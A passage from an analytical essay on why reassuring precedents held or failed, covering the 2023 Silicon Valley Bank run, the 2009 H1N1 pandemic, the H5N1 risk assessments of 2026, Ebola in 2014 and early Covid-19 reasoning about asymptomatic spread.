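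Greenwood and colleagues also considered a policy, such as requiring banks to hold much more capital, that would reduce the damage from a crisis by 30% but lower GDP by 1% for two years if no crisis was coming. They calculated that the policy would be worthwhile once the risk of a crisis within three years passed 31%. In normal times that risk is 7%, or about one in fourteen, so the absence of a boom is a good enough reason for a government to do without the policy, even though a crisis could still follow.

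The historical figures may not hold exactly in the future. Greenwood points out that if governments respond to booms by raising capital requirements, fewer booms should end in crises, and the red zone will become a weaker predictor. Lending has also been moving from banks to private credit funds. He cites recent evidence that these funds borrow less than banks do, which should make a run on them less dangerous.

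### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after an old-fashioned run on deposits. The Californian bank served mainly technology start-ups and their investors, who kept large sums in their accounts. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital, and its customers began to withdraw their money.

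Deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 by then, but about 94% of the bank's deposits were above the limit. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. The review put much of the blame on the bank's managers and directors. It also found that the Federal Reserve's supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they identified.

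Banks report estimates of their uninsured deposits, so anyone who believed that insurance had ended runs on ordinary deposits could have checked how many of this bank's deposits were insured. The uninsured share had been high well before the run. The run gave almost no warning, since the bank was closed about two days after its announcement. Supervisors therefore could not safely wait for withdrawals to begin, but they could have acted on the bank's dependence on uninsured deposits months earlier.

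Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May, but the United States did not have another general crisis like the one in 2008. Analysts who predicted this in March were right, partly because the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature on 12 March, including uninsured ones.

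## Influenza: the 2009 pandemic and the bird flu virus H5N1

Before 2009, influenza experts had only three well-documented pandemics to learn from, those of 1918, 1957 and 1968, whereas economists could test their ideas about financial crises on dozens of cases. The experts used these three to form a rule about what a flu pandemic requires, which the 2009 pandemic contradicted. Health agencies judged the bird flu virus H5N1 a low risk to the public because it does not spread efficiently between people, and that judgment has held for almost thirty years.

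### The new-subtype rule

Influenza A viruses, which cause flu pandemics, carry two surface proteins, haemagglutinin (H) and neuraminidase (N), that trigger the immune system. Virologists sort the viruses into subtypes, such as H1N1 or H5N1, by their versions of these proteins. People who have recovered from one flu virus have some protection against similar ones, so a virus can cause a pandemic only if many people have little immunity to it.

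Most experts thought a pandemic required a subtype new to humans. In Medical Xpress' *Origins of the pandemic* (2011), the German virologist Hans Dieter Klenk describes the belief that a pandemic occurs when a virus with a new H protein, or with new versions of both the H and N proteins, spreads through the population. The historical record fitted this belief, as the 1918 virus was H1N1, the 1957 virus H2N2 and the 1968 virus H3N2.

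Experts also expected the next pandemic virus to come from birds in Asia. Nelson, in *The Hunt for a Pandemic's Origins*, recalls that bird strains caused all three twentieth-century pandemics. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 came from Asia, as did H5N1 and the SARS virus, which nearly caused a pandemic in 2003. Asia was also a plausible source because, according to *The peculiar characteristics and advancement in diagnostic methodologies of influenza A virus*, people, poultry, pigs and wild birds live close together in East Asia, and flu viruses there often exchange genes.

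The three pandemics all involved a new subtype, but with so few cases, the 95% upper bound on the share of flu pandemics that could start without one is 63%. Even three may be an overcount, because scientists did not isolate a human flu virus until 1933 and can only infer which subtypes people had met before 1918. The expectation about Asia rested mainly on two pandemics.

*Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (Kilbourne, 2006) also describes a near-exception, an H1N1 virus that spread around the world in 1947, when H1N1 was already the usual human subtype. The virus had changed so much that a vaccine based on a 1943 strain, which had worked in two earlier seasons, completely failed to protect American troops. Kilbourne calls this a "pseudopandemic", partly because it caused relatively few deaths. Anyone who counted it as a mild pandemic would have had four cases and one exception.

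Whether the rule had exceptions therefore depended partly on what counted as a pandemic. *A year of terror and a century of reflection*, a review published ten years after the 2009 pandemic, still includes an H protein unrelated to earlier strains in its definition. This definition rules out counterexamples to the rule, much as a loose definition of foreign threat could for Skocpol's claim about revolutions, but a virus that falls outside it could still cause harm.

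Before the 2009 pandemic, Dowdle (2006) warned in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that scientists did not fully understand the conditions that lead to flu pandemics.

### A pandemic from a familiar subtype

On 17 April 2009 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that a new flu virus had infected two children in neighbouring counties in California. Within about a week, Canadian laboratories had found the same virus in patients from Mexico, where the outbreak may have begun by 18 March. Smith, Vijaykrishna and colleagues report in *Origins and Evolutionary Genomics of the 2009 Swine-Origin H1N1 Influenza A Epidemic* that the virus had reached 30 countries by 11 May. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Nelson puts the death toll at about 200,000.

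The 2009 pandemic virus contradicted all three expectations. It was H1N1, a subtype that had been circulating in people since 1977. It came from pigs, and doctors first identified it in North America.

Klenk, Garten and Matrosovich (2011), in *Molecular mechanisms of interspecies transmission and pathogenicity of influenza viruses*, concluded that a sufficiently different virus of a familiar subtype can cause a pandemic, so a new subtype is not always necessary. The H protein of the 2009 virus came from a lineage that had circulated in pigs since 1918, while the H1 viruses in people had been changing separately. Most young people had little immunity to the pig version. Older people probably had some protection, which fits the unusually heavy toll on the young.

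The underlying condition for a pandemic was present in 2009. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* describes a pandemic as occurring when an animal flu virus to which people have little or no immunity becomes capable of sustained spread between people. That description fits 2009 as well as it fits 1957. Subtype had been used as a convenient stand-in for immunity, and the two had matched in the three earlier pandemics. A survey of antibodies to pig viruses before 2009 could in principle have shown that they might not always match.

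Pigs were also a known danger. Senanayake (2009), in *A pandemic that's not bird flu*, cites a review that found 50 human infections with pig flu between 1958 and 2005. The infections killed 17% of the civilian patients, and in two clusters the virus had probably spread a little between people. H5N1 had infected hundreds of people in a few years, many of them fatally, so it understandably got more attention.

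### The origin in Mexican pigs

Few people argued outright that Mexican pigs could not start a pandemic, but researchers' choices about where to look for flu viruses reflected that assumption. When the 2009 pandemic began, they had no complete genome of a flu virus from Mexico's large pig herds.

The genome of the 2009 virus combined material from three lineages of pig flu. Two were common in North America, but the third was known only from Europe and Asia. Flu viruses can swap whole pieces of their genomes when they infect the same animal, so these lineages must have mixed somewhere. The closest known relatives of the new virus came from pigs in Hong Kong, which suggested that the mixing happened in Asia. But about ten years of unobserved evolution separated them from the pandemic virus, and nobody could explain why a virus from Asian pigs would cause its first outbreak in Mexico.

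Mena, Nelson and colleagues (2016) largely settled this question in *Origins of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic in swine in Mexico*. They sequenced 58 viruses taken from sick pigs in six Mexican states between 2010 and 2014. Eighteen, all from central-west Mexico, had the same combination of lineages as the pandemic virus and were more closely related to it than any other known pig viruses. Mena and colleagues concluded that the pandemic virus had evolved in central Mexico, "a region not considered a pandemic risk".

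The trade in live pigs had brought the lineages together. From the 1990s, farmers imported large numbers of pigs into Mexico from the United States and smaller numbers from Europe, and nobody routinely tested them for flu. The European viruses then circulated in Mexico unnoticed for more than a decade. Mena and colleagues could not completely rule out a virus arriving from Asia, because trade records and samples have gaps, but Asia exports very few live pigs. They also could not identify the Mexican state where the virus jumped to humans.

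This was an unplanned substitute route, like the private borrowing behind the Asian financial crisis. The evidence that Asia was the main source of pandemic viruses came largely from before the long-distance pig trade expanded. Nelson writes that after the pandemic, scientists easily accepted an Asian origin because it matched where they had presumed the next pandemic would arise. It took seven years to trace the virus to Mexico.

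### What planning for bird flu was worth

Governments had spent years preparing for a bird flu pandemic, and much of that work was useful against a pig virus. In the first weeks of the outbreak, Senanayake noted that Australia had designed its preparedness programmes particularly for bird flu, but he hoped they would still help. The new virus was sensitive to existing antiviral drugs, and global networks of health agencies could share information quickly. Manufacturers could develop a vaccine within about three months, though too late for people infected early. His expectation was reasonable, but it was too early to measure how much the preparation helped.

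Surveillance for H5N1 was much less useful against the 2009 virus. A programme that samples poultry in Asia cannot detect a new virus in Mexican pigs, and health agencies learned of this one only after it was spreading between people. Some governments also culled pigs that year, which Nelson considers misdirected.

The mistaken rule did less damage than it might have, because a hospital plan or an antiviral drug can help with almost any flu pandemic, whichever animal the virus came from. Experts were wrong about the source, but they had not used the rule to argue that no pandemic was coming. The same mistake would have done much more harm to a government that prepared only once a new subtype appeared.

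Klenk drew a similar lesson in Medical Xpress, arguing that researchers should monitor more than a few viruses and that pandemic plans should be flexible. Funding for flu surveillance in pigs rose after 2009, but Nelson reports that it was drying up again a few years later.

### Why H5N1 has seemed a low risk since 1997

H5N1 first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. It has since killed hundreds of people, most of whom caught it from birds. Health agencies have feared that it could cause a pandemic and have prepared for one, but they judge the current risk to the general public to be low.

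Their argument depends on how flu spreads. If each infected person passes a virus to fewer than one other person on average, every chain of infections soon dies out. A virus that only reaches people from animals can kill many farm workers, but it can't cause a pandemic. Sustained spread between people is a necessary condition for a pandemic by definition, so this claim doesn't rely on a handful of past pandemics.

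FAO/WHO/WOAH (2026), a joint assessment by the United Nations' food and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health, repeated the low rating in May. It found that the circulating viruses would need further genetic changes to spread efficiently between people. It also reported that human immunity to the virus's H protein is expected to be minimal, so one of the two conditions for a pandemic is already in place. The low rating therefore depends on the viruses still being unable to spread efficiently between people, and is more fragile than if both conditions were missing.

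Almost thirty years without an H5N1 pandemic are limited evidence that one is unlikely. Even if every year since 1997 were an independent test, the 95% upper bound on the risk would be 9.8% a year. Conditions have also changed over those years, since the virus has recently spread to many more mammals. By March 2026 it had infected 1,088 American dairy herds in 19 states. Most of the confidence that a pandemic is unlikely has to come from knowledge of the virus and from continued evidence that it isn't spreading between people.

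Other patterns in the record are even weaker. *The Mobility of Eurasian Avian-like M2 Is Determined by Residue E79* notes that only viruses with H1, H2 or H3 proteins are known to have caused pandemics. This pattern and the new-subtype rule are drawn from nearly the same pandemics, but they point to opposite conclusions about H5N1. The first could be taken as a reason not to worry about H5, while the new-subtype rule would make H5N1 one of the more worrying viruses because it is new to humans. The assessments are right not to rely on either pattern.

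### The American cases of late 2026

In October and November 2026, American authorities reported five human H5N1 infections, three in Washington State and two in Oregon. One of the Washington patients, who had underlying health conditions, died on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. All five patients worked on dairy farms, according to CDC's report on the latest case, quoted in *Oregon Human Case #2* (Hogvet51, 2026).

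The CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026), published on 23 November, counted 75 infections with H5 viruses and three deaths in the United States since 2024. Most patients had been exposed to infected animals and had mild illness. The agency had found no spread between people in the country and still rated the risk to the public as low.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) published its own assessment on 1 December, reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Oregon's second patient had brought the total to 76. No close contact of the five recent patients had become a new case. The European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had had no confirmed human H5N1 infections. ECDC rated the risk there as low for the general population and low to moderate for people exposed to infected animals or contaminated places.

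ECDC describes spread between people as rare, while CDC and the joint assessment report none. The difference is smaller than it looks, because ECDC's wording can cover a few probable cases of such spread in other countries in earlier years, where the chains of infection ended. The reassurance would still be true after one more such chain, but not after a long one.

The death is also weak evidence about the risk of a pandemic, since this patient had been exposed to infected cattle. It is more relevant to the risk farm workers face. In *"Low Risk" for Whom?*, written for a network of clinicians who treat migrant workers, Seda (2026) asks whom the official label describes. The label describes the risk to the public, but ECDC reports that CDC puts the risk to people in contact with infected animals at moderate to high.

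### How well the missing condition can be observed

The reliability of a low estimate depends on how likely someone would be to notice if the virus began to spread. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an undetected chain of human infections is under way. If surveillance would detect such a chain 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.2%. If it would detect one only 40% of the time, the chance is still about 0.6%.

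Two cases in Oregon suggest that American surveillance works. The second patient reported an eye infection to the local health department, and state and federal laboratories identified the virus. According to *Oregon reports its first human bird flu case of 2026* (Herriman, 2026), a state health official called the detection of the first case evidence that the system was working. But this kind of detection depends on workers noticing mild symptoms and being willing to report them, and detecting some cases doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

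Tests can miss infections too. *Fatal Human Case of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N5)*, a CDC report, describes a Washington resident who in November 2025 became the first person known to have caught H5N5, a related bird flu virus. Several samples from the upper airways tested negative before one from the lungs tested positive. A patient with milder illness might not have had that last test.

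Of the 76 people infected in the United States, three had no known exposure to animals. Undetected spread between people would produce cases like these, but so would forgotten or unnoticed contact with an animal. The second explanation fits better because there were only three such cases and no growing cluster around them.

Case reporting was also slow in the autumn of 2026. James (2026), in *First US bird flu death in a year*, found that Yakima County's website listed three human cases while a Washington State table listed one. ECDC said on 1 December that it had no epidemiological details about Oregon's second case. These delays would matter a great deal if the virus were spreading between people, because the warning time could be very short, but they don't suggest that it was.

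A flu virus that has begun to spread efficiently may leave only weeks of warning. In 2009, CDC's announcement came about thirty days after the possible start of the outbreak in Mexico City, and the virus reached 30 countries within another 24 days. If infections double every three days, five cases become about 5,000 in a month. By contrast, Egypt needed eleven months of detailed planning before it attacked Israel, and an American credit boom was visible for years before the crisis. Earlier genetic changes in a flu virus could give more warning if someone samples the right animals and patients. According to the joint assessment, its conclusions "may change rapidly".

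"Low" therefore describes the present risk. If H5N1 had a 1% chance each year of starting to spread efficiently, the risk would be under 0.1% in the coming month but almost 10% over ten years. Today's assessments give no probabilities, so they are compatible with both figures. A hospital can rely on these assessments when deciding whether to cancel next week's operations, but a government deciding whether to invest in vaccine factories needs a longer forecast.

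European planners have tried to prepare for a sudden change. In December 2025 ECDC published a guide that links public health measures to scenarios defined in advance, so that officials know how to respond to each. But national preparations are uneven. Of the 27 countries that answered the survey in ECDC's *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026), eight had recommendations for vaccinating people against H5 viruses, eight were developing them and eleven had no plans.

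Even perfect monitoring of H5N1 would provide little information about other flu viruses. Of the 13 human infections with bird and pig flu that WHO recorded in the first quarter of 2026, only four were H5N1, according to CIDRAP's *WHO reports H5N1 death among variant zoonotic flu cases seen this year* (2026). An official who said in early 2009 that H5N1 was unlikely to cause a pandemic that year would have been right, but another flu virus caused one. The base rate of four flu pandemics since 1918, or a little under 4% a year, is a better starting point for estimating the risk of a flu pandemic from any source.

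## Ebola in 2014 and the coronavirus in 2020

Unlike H5N1, Ebola and the coronavirus that emerged in 2019 could already spread efficiently between people. Experts were reassured by other features of earlier outbreaks. In early 2014 many expected the Ebola outbreak to stay small because earlier ones had. In January 2020 leading officials thought they could contain the new coronavirus because two related viruses had not spread from people without symptoms. The Ebola epidemic ended in 2016 with more than 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths, and the coronavirus killed millions.

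### Ebola's record of small outbreaks

Before 2014, the largest Ebola outbreak had infected 425 people in Uganda in 2000 and 2001. Butler also reported in *Largest ever Ebola outbreak is not a global threat* (July 2014) that only seven of the few dozen earlier outbreaks had more than 100 cases.

There were good reasons for this record. People catch Ebola through contact with the blood or other body fluids of a patient or corpse, and patients are not infectious until they have symptoms. Health workers could therefore stop an outbreak by isolating the sick and watching their contacts for 21 days, the longest the disease takes to appear. WHO's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015), a review of the epidemic's first year, reports that all earlier outbreaks had stayed largely in remote rural areas and that the agency and its partners had controlled them in three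 weeks to three months.

The record was weaker statistical evidence than it seemed. Butler counted 19 outbreaks since 1976 with more than ten victims. Even if each was an independent test and none before 2014 became a large epidemic, the 95% upper bound on the chance of the next one becoming large is about 15%. That bound also assumes that the next outbreak will happen in places similar to the earlier ones, but West Africa had never had an outbreak.

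### The dispute of spring 2014

On 22 March 2014, Guinea's health ministry declared an Ebola outbreak near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. A week later, WHO's spokesman, Gregory Hartl, stressed on social media that Ebola had a history of limited spread in communities. Avian Flu Diary reports that he called the situation an outbreak and definitely not an epidemic.

On 31 March the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called the outbreak unprecedented because the cases were so widely scattered. One was in Conakry, the capital, 650 km from the town where MSF had started work. Hartl objected the next day. IOL's *WHO downplays Ebola outbreak* (2014) quotes him calling the outbreak "relatively small still", since Guinea had 122 cases and the biggest earlier outbreak had passed 400. He added that Ebola had reached a capital before, in Libreville, Gabon, in the 1990s.

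Hartl's facts were correct, but they were mostly about how many cases there had been so far, while MSF was worried about where the cases were. Its director general, Bruno Jochum, replied that an outbreak in several places at once, including a city of about two million people, was exceptional for Ebola. Ben Neuman, a virologist at the University of Reading, warned that an outbreak in Conakry "could lead to a humanitarian disaster".

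The location of the cases mattered because few people anywhere had experience of Ebola. In MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015), the public health specialist Armand Sprecher recalls that in the past "Ebola stood still for us", so a team could set up in one area and contain it. In 2014 MSF had to keep moving a handful of experienced staff between distant towns.

WHO soon sounded more worried. On 8 April its assistant director-general, Keiji Fukuda, called the outbreak one of the most challenging the agency had ever faced (Fowler 2014, *West Africa Ebola outbreak among 'most challenging' ever*). He also noted that this part of Africa had not had an Ebola outbreak before.

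Events in May seemed to support the original expectation. Cases fell in the forest region of Guinea where the outbreak had begun. Liberia went 21 days without a new case, and MSF moved its Liberia team back to Guinea. Sierra Leone had no confirmed cases. Some patients found in Guinea in March had reportedly come from there, but investigators who followed up those reports had found no Ebola.

An outbreak had gone undetected in Sierra Leone, which confirmed its first case on 26 May. When MSF opened a treatment centre in the district of Kailahun, it found cases everywhere. The virus spread back into Guinea and Liberia. On 21 June MSF declared the epidemic out of control, but government authorities and WHO staff in Guinea and Sierra Leone insisted it was under control.

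MSF's account is partly a defence of its own conduct, though press reports from April 2014 confirm the first dispute. MSF also admits it was unprepared for the epidemic's size. It had noticed that the outbreak differed from earlier ones, but could not tell how much worse this one would become.

### Why this outbreak grew

WHO's review describes Ebola in West Africa as "an old disease in a new context". The virus differed genetically from earlier strains, but the agency found that this did not affect how it passed between people or how long patients were infectious. The outbreak differed from earlier ones mainly in the places it reached.

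In earlier outbreaks, cities had only a few scattered cases. In 2014 the capitals of all three countries became centres of intense transmission, and the virus moved quickly through crowded slums. WHO cites estimates that people in the region travelled about seven times as much as people elsewhere. They often crossed borders to find work or visit relatives, and patients crossed to look for empty treatment beds. Health workers tracing the patients' contacts could not cross as easily.

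Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had recently come through years of civil war and unrest, and had only one or two doctors per 100,000 people. None of those doctors had treated Ebola, whose early symptoms look like those of malaria. Guinea and its international partners took nearly three months to identify the virus. In central Africa, by contrast, doctors knew to suspect Ebola, and laboratories could test for it. Funerals in which mourners touched the body caused many infections in West Africa, but they had also done so in earlier outbreaks.

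The small Ebola outbreaks before 2014 had happened in remote villages, in countries that knew how to deal with the virus. People had attributed the outbreaks' size mainly to the virus itself, and expected outbreaks to stay small in places without those advantages.

In late July 2014, when there were about 1,200 confirmed and suspected cases, Butler correctly argued that Ebola was not a global threat. He reasoned that it is hard to catch and that a working health system should be able to stop it spreading from an infected traveller. He had also identified the places where containment was already failing. The virus reached Nigeria, Senegal, Mali, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none of them had an epidemic like those in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

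### When isolating the sick is enough

The fact that Ebola does not spread before symptoms made the epidemic possible to stop, but did not guarantee that anyone would stop it. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out what this property is worth. Their model uses two numbers:

- **R0** is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes.
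- **θ** (theta) is the share of those infections that happen before the patient has symptoms, or that come from people who never develop any.

If health workers isolate every patient at the first symptom, they prevent all the later infections, and each patient infects R0 × θ others on average. The outbreak dies out only if

R0 × θ < 1

With an R0 of 3, for example, isolation alone can work only if less than a third of transmission happens without symptoms.

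In practice, isolation prevents only a share ε of the infections that would occur after symptoms begin, so each patient still infects R0 × (1 − ε + εθ) others. For a disease like Ebola, θ is close to zero. If each patient would otherwise infect two people, isolation has to prevent more than half of those infections for the epidemic to shrink. If it prevents only 40%, each patient infects 1.2 others and the epidemic keeps growing, even if nobody spreads the virus before falling ill. Delays in isolation have a similar effect, because a patient who stays at home for several days after falling ill can infect relatives much as a symptomless carrier would.

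Fraser and colleagues developed the model after the epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed at least 800 people before health agencies contained it in 2003. For SARS, they estimated an R0 of 2 to 4 and a θ below 11%. Patients carried the most virus five to ten days after falling ill, so doctors had time to isolate them before they became very infectious.

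R0 × θ for SARS was therefore at most 0.44, well below the limit. If isolation prevented 90% of later infections, each patient would infect no more than about 0.8 others. If it prevented only 75%, that figure could be as high as 1.3. SARS was unusually easy to control, but controlling it still required fast and thorough work.

### The claim of 28 January 2020

The new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. By 28 January 2020 China had reported 4,500 cases and the United States five. At a press conference that day, Anthony Fauci, director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, discussed whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. He said that in the history of respiratory viruses, "asymptomatic transmission has never been the driver of outbreaks", according to Israel National News.

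Fauci did not rule out symptomless transmission, but he said that even if it happened, everything scientists knew about coronaviruses suggested it would not drive an epidemic (Holubar, 2020, *Top U.S. Health Officials Share Information about Wuhan Coronavirus*). CIDRAP reports that the officials referred throughout to experience with SARS, avian flu and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another severe coronavirus disease. Canada's chief public health officer, Theresa Tam, reasoned the same way in testimony published by openparliament.ca. She cited SARS, MERS and the milder coronaviruses, and concluded that symptomless spread was probably rare and did not drive epidemics.

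SARS and MERS had spread only from people with symptoms, according to KPBS's *Does The New Coronavirus Spread Silently?* (2020). But two viruses are a small sample, and if we treat them as independent, as many as 78% of dangerous new coronaviruses could still spread from people without symptoms (95% upper bound).

The milder coronaviruses were also less reassuring than Tam suggested. Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University had studied four that usually cause nothing worse than a cold, and found that many people shed them without reporting symptoms. He could not say whether they shed enough to infect anyone. Influenza was stronger evidence against a claim about all respiratory viruses, because Fraser and colleagues had estimated that 30% to 50% of its transmission happened before symptoms.

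Another difficulty is that Fauci's statement about the "driver" of outbreaks could be true even if isolating sick people would not stop the epidemic. If 40% of transmission comes from people without symptoms, most infections still come from people who are visibly ill, who could fairly be called the driver. But with an R0 of 3, people without symptoms would still cause an average of 1.2 new infections per case, enough to keep the epidemic growing after every sick person had gone into isolation.

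### A counterexample that was wrong

According to SouthGATV's *'There's no doubt'*, China's health minister, Ma Xiaowei, had already described symptomless spread on 26 January, but American officials were unconvinced because China had offered no data.

On 30 January the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a letter from doctors in Munich. They described a business traveller from China who seemed well during her visit but infected a German colleague, who then infected others. Fauci changed his position the next day, saying at a White House briefing that the German report showed symptomless transmission was "absolutely the case". He contrasted the virus with Ebola, which only very ill people transmit, and asked how anyone could screen travellers without symptoms.

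On the same day, the CDC announced a 14-day quarantine for 195 people evacuated from Wuhan, its first quarantine order in more than 50 years. Nancy Messonnier, who led the agency's work on respiratory diseases, cited reports of spread by people without symptoms as one of several reasons. She added that the agency still needed to learn how much such spread contributed to the outbreak in China.

The Munich letter was wrong about the traveller. According to University of Washington's *Study claiming new coronavirus can be transmitted by people without symptoms* (2020), *Science* reported on 3 February that she had had symptoms in Germany. The doctors had not spoken to her before publishing and had relied on what four of their patients told them. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, said in DW's *Germany* (2020) that she might have had mild, non-specific symptoms, but that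 people without symptoms could still transmit the virus in isolated cases.

Officials drew different conclusions from the correction. Tam cited it when she told Canadian MPs that people without symptoms were very unlikely to be the key driver of an epidemic. Fauci told reporters that it did not change his view, because trusted colleagues in China had assured him that people without symptoms did transmit the virus. But he also repeated that such transmission was not the main driver of respiratory outbreaks.

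Fauci's response was closer to what the evidence supported. Discrediting one reported case of symptomless spread weakened the evidence that it happened, but did not show that it was rare. After the correction, officials knew about as little as they had before the letter appeared.

Later in February, when deaths had passed 2,000, Fauci told PBS that he expected symptomless transmission to prove real, and that nobody knew whether it was a minor or a substantial part of the outbreak. He had accepted within three days that it happened, but took about three weeks to treat its importance as unknown.

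Some confusion still remained on 8 June 2020, when WHO's Maria Van Kerkhove called asymptomatic transmission "very rare". She explained the next day that she meant only transmission by people who never develop symptoms (Akst, *WHO Comments Breed Confusion Over Asymptomatic Spread of COVID-19*). People who fall ill later can infect others before their symptoms appear. Both groups count towards θ, because health workers who wait for symptoms miss both.

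### What the early estimates implied

In the following months, He and colleagues (2020) estimated that people caused 44% of infections before their own symptoms began. *Role of presymptomatic transmission of COVID-19*, a study of 47 clusters in Beijing, quotes this result with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 69%. At the January press conference, the US health secretary had cited a range of 1.5 to 3.5 for R0.

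The table compares these figures with the estimates by Fraser and colleagues for older diseases. The last column gives the average number of people each patient would still infect if isolation at the first symptom were perfect.

| Disease | R0 | Share of transmission without symptoms (θ) | R0 × θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | below 11% | below 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2 |
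| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30 to 50% | up to about 10 |
| New coronavirus, early 2020 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 25 to 69% | 0.4 to 2.4 |

With an R0 of 2.5 and a θ of 44%, the middle of each range, each coronavirus patient would infect 1.1 others even with perfect isolation. That is only slightly above the limit, but it is two and a half times the highest figure for SARS, and isolation in practice is far from perfect. Contact tracing and quarantine could still bring the number below the limit, because they can separate infected people from others before symptoms appear.

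The 44% is a rough estimate. *COVID-19 infectivity profile correction* (Ashcroft, Huisman and colleagues, 2020) found that He and colleagues had accidentally dropped two data points, and that restoring them substantially changed the estimated timing of infectiousness. In the Beijing study, the share could be anywhere from 15% to 81%, because 15 of the 100 secondary cases had met the original patient only before the patient's symptoms began, and another 66 had met the patient both before and after.

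*Presymptomatic Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* attributes 6.4% of local infections in Singapore to transmission before symptoms. That figure is closer to a minimum, because the investigators counted only clusters where such transmission was the likely explanation. Other estimates may be too high. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* explains that people with few symptoms cause a growing share of infections as hospitals get better at isolating the sick, so a study done where isolation is fast will overstate θ.

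These estimates are far too high and too uncertain to support the confidence that officials drew from SARS, though they don't prove that isolation alone was bound to fail.

### An absent condition and an unmeasured one

Fauci and Tam can fairly defend their reasoning by pointing out that it had worked before. Health agencies contained SARS in 2003 by isolating patients, which worked largely because patients rarely infected anyone before falling ill. If the new virus had behaved the same way, isolation could have contained it too. The link between transmission before symptoms and containment also follows from how epidemics grow, so it had a much stronger basis than a pattern in past outbreaks.

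American and Canadian officials assumed the wrong value for θ in January 2020. Researchers had found almost no early transmission of SARS, so the precondition for an epidemic that isolation can't stop was absent in 2003. The officials applied the SARS result to the new virus without having measured its early transmission.

Suppose an official gave a 70% chance that the coronavirus would behave like SARS, in which case isolation had a 10% chance of failing, and a 30% chance that it would spread early in an infection, as influenza does, in which case isolation had a 90% chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%. An official who assumed there would be no early spread would have put it at 10%.

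The lack of confirmed cases of symptomless spread was also weak evidence against it, because such cases are hard to find. Most countries were testing people who were already ill. Messonnier said on 31 January that the CDC did not know how accurate its test was in people who had no symptoms yet.

Fraser and colleagues wrote in 2004 that measuring θ should be a priority in any outbreak of a new disease, and that tracing the contacts of the first few hundred patients could provide an estimate. China had several thousand patients by 28 January, so the information could have existed, but American officials had not seen it. They were asking China to admit CDC experts, partly to examine this question.

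They also prepared in case they were wrong. Fauci said in January that his institute was proceeding as if it would have to deploy a vaccine, and the quarantine of the evacuees included people who felt well. Other measures, including airport screening, did depend on symptoms. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* cites models in which screening travellers before departure and on arrival would catch only 34% to 54% of infected passengers. In January the CDC did not recommend masks for the general public, and it began to recommend cloth face coverings only around the start of April.

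### Planning for influenza in Britain

While American officials reasoned from SARS, British planners had prepared for influenza. According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* of July 2024 concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and that even its influenza plan was inadequate for a pandemic like Covid-19. The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that the Inquiry criticised officials for planning only for influenza and neglecting other pathogens, such as coronaviruses.

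Planning for influenza first was sensible, because it had caused four pandemics since 1918. Preparations for bird flu had also helped against the 2009 swine flu, but both were influenza viruses, and a coronavirus calls for somewhat different measures. Fraser and colleagues thought contact tracing probably wouldn't be feasible against influenza, because people develop symptoms only about two days after infection. For the new coronavirus the delay was about five days, which gave tracers more time to reach people before they infected others. A government that plans only for influenza has little reason to build a large tracing system.

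The outbreak that began with the traveller to Munich shows that tracing could work on a small scale. According to *Epidemiology and transmission characteristics of early COVID-19 cases*, the Bavarian authorities at first tested all contacts, with or without symptoms, and stopped the outbreak at 16 cases. But people returning from holidays abroad later reintroduced the virus many times, and Bavaria had 3,546 reported cases by 19 March.

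The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, described the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, reports the Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March 2020. Scientific advisers did not recommend changing the policy then because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The BBC adds that key advisers later admitted underestimating how fast the virus spread and overestimating their ability to control it. If infections double every three days, a government relying on two-week-old figures faces about 25 times as many infections as it thinks.

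## What separates the reassurances that held from those that failed

The table compares the main cases. "Basis" is the reason for thinking the catastrophe required the precondition, and "earlier cases" is the record people could cite at the time.

| Case | Supposed precondition | Basis | Earlier cases | Route without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Egyptian air power | Mechanism, for a war to retake Sinai | One; the War of Attrition did not fit | Anti-aircraft missiles and a short advance | War |
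| Ukraine, 2022 | Enough troops, at a bearable cost | Mechanism, for a successful invasion | No clear set of cases | None; Russia attacked with too few troops | Invasion |
| Countries at peace for ten years | Recent violence | Past regularity | 2,112 outbreaks | Any first outbreak | Peace in about 99.8% of months |
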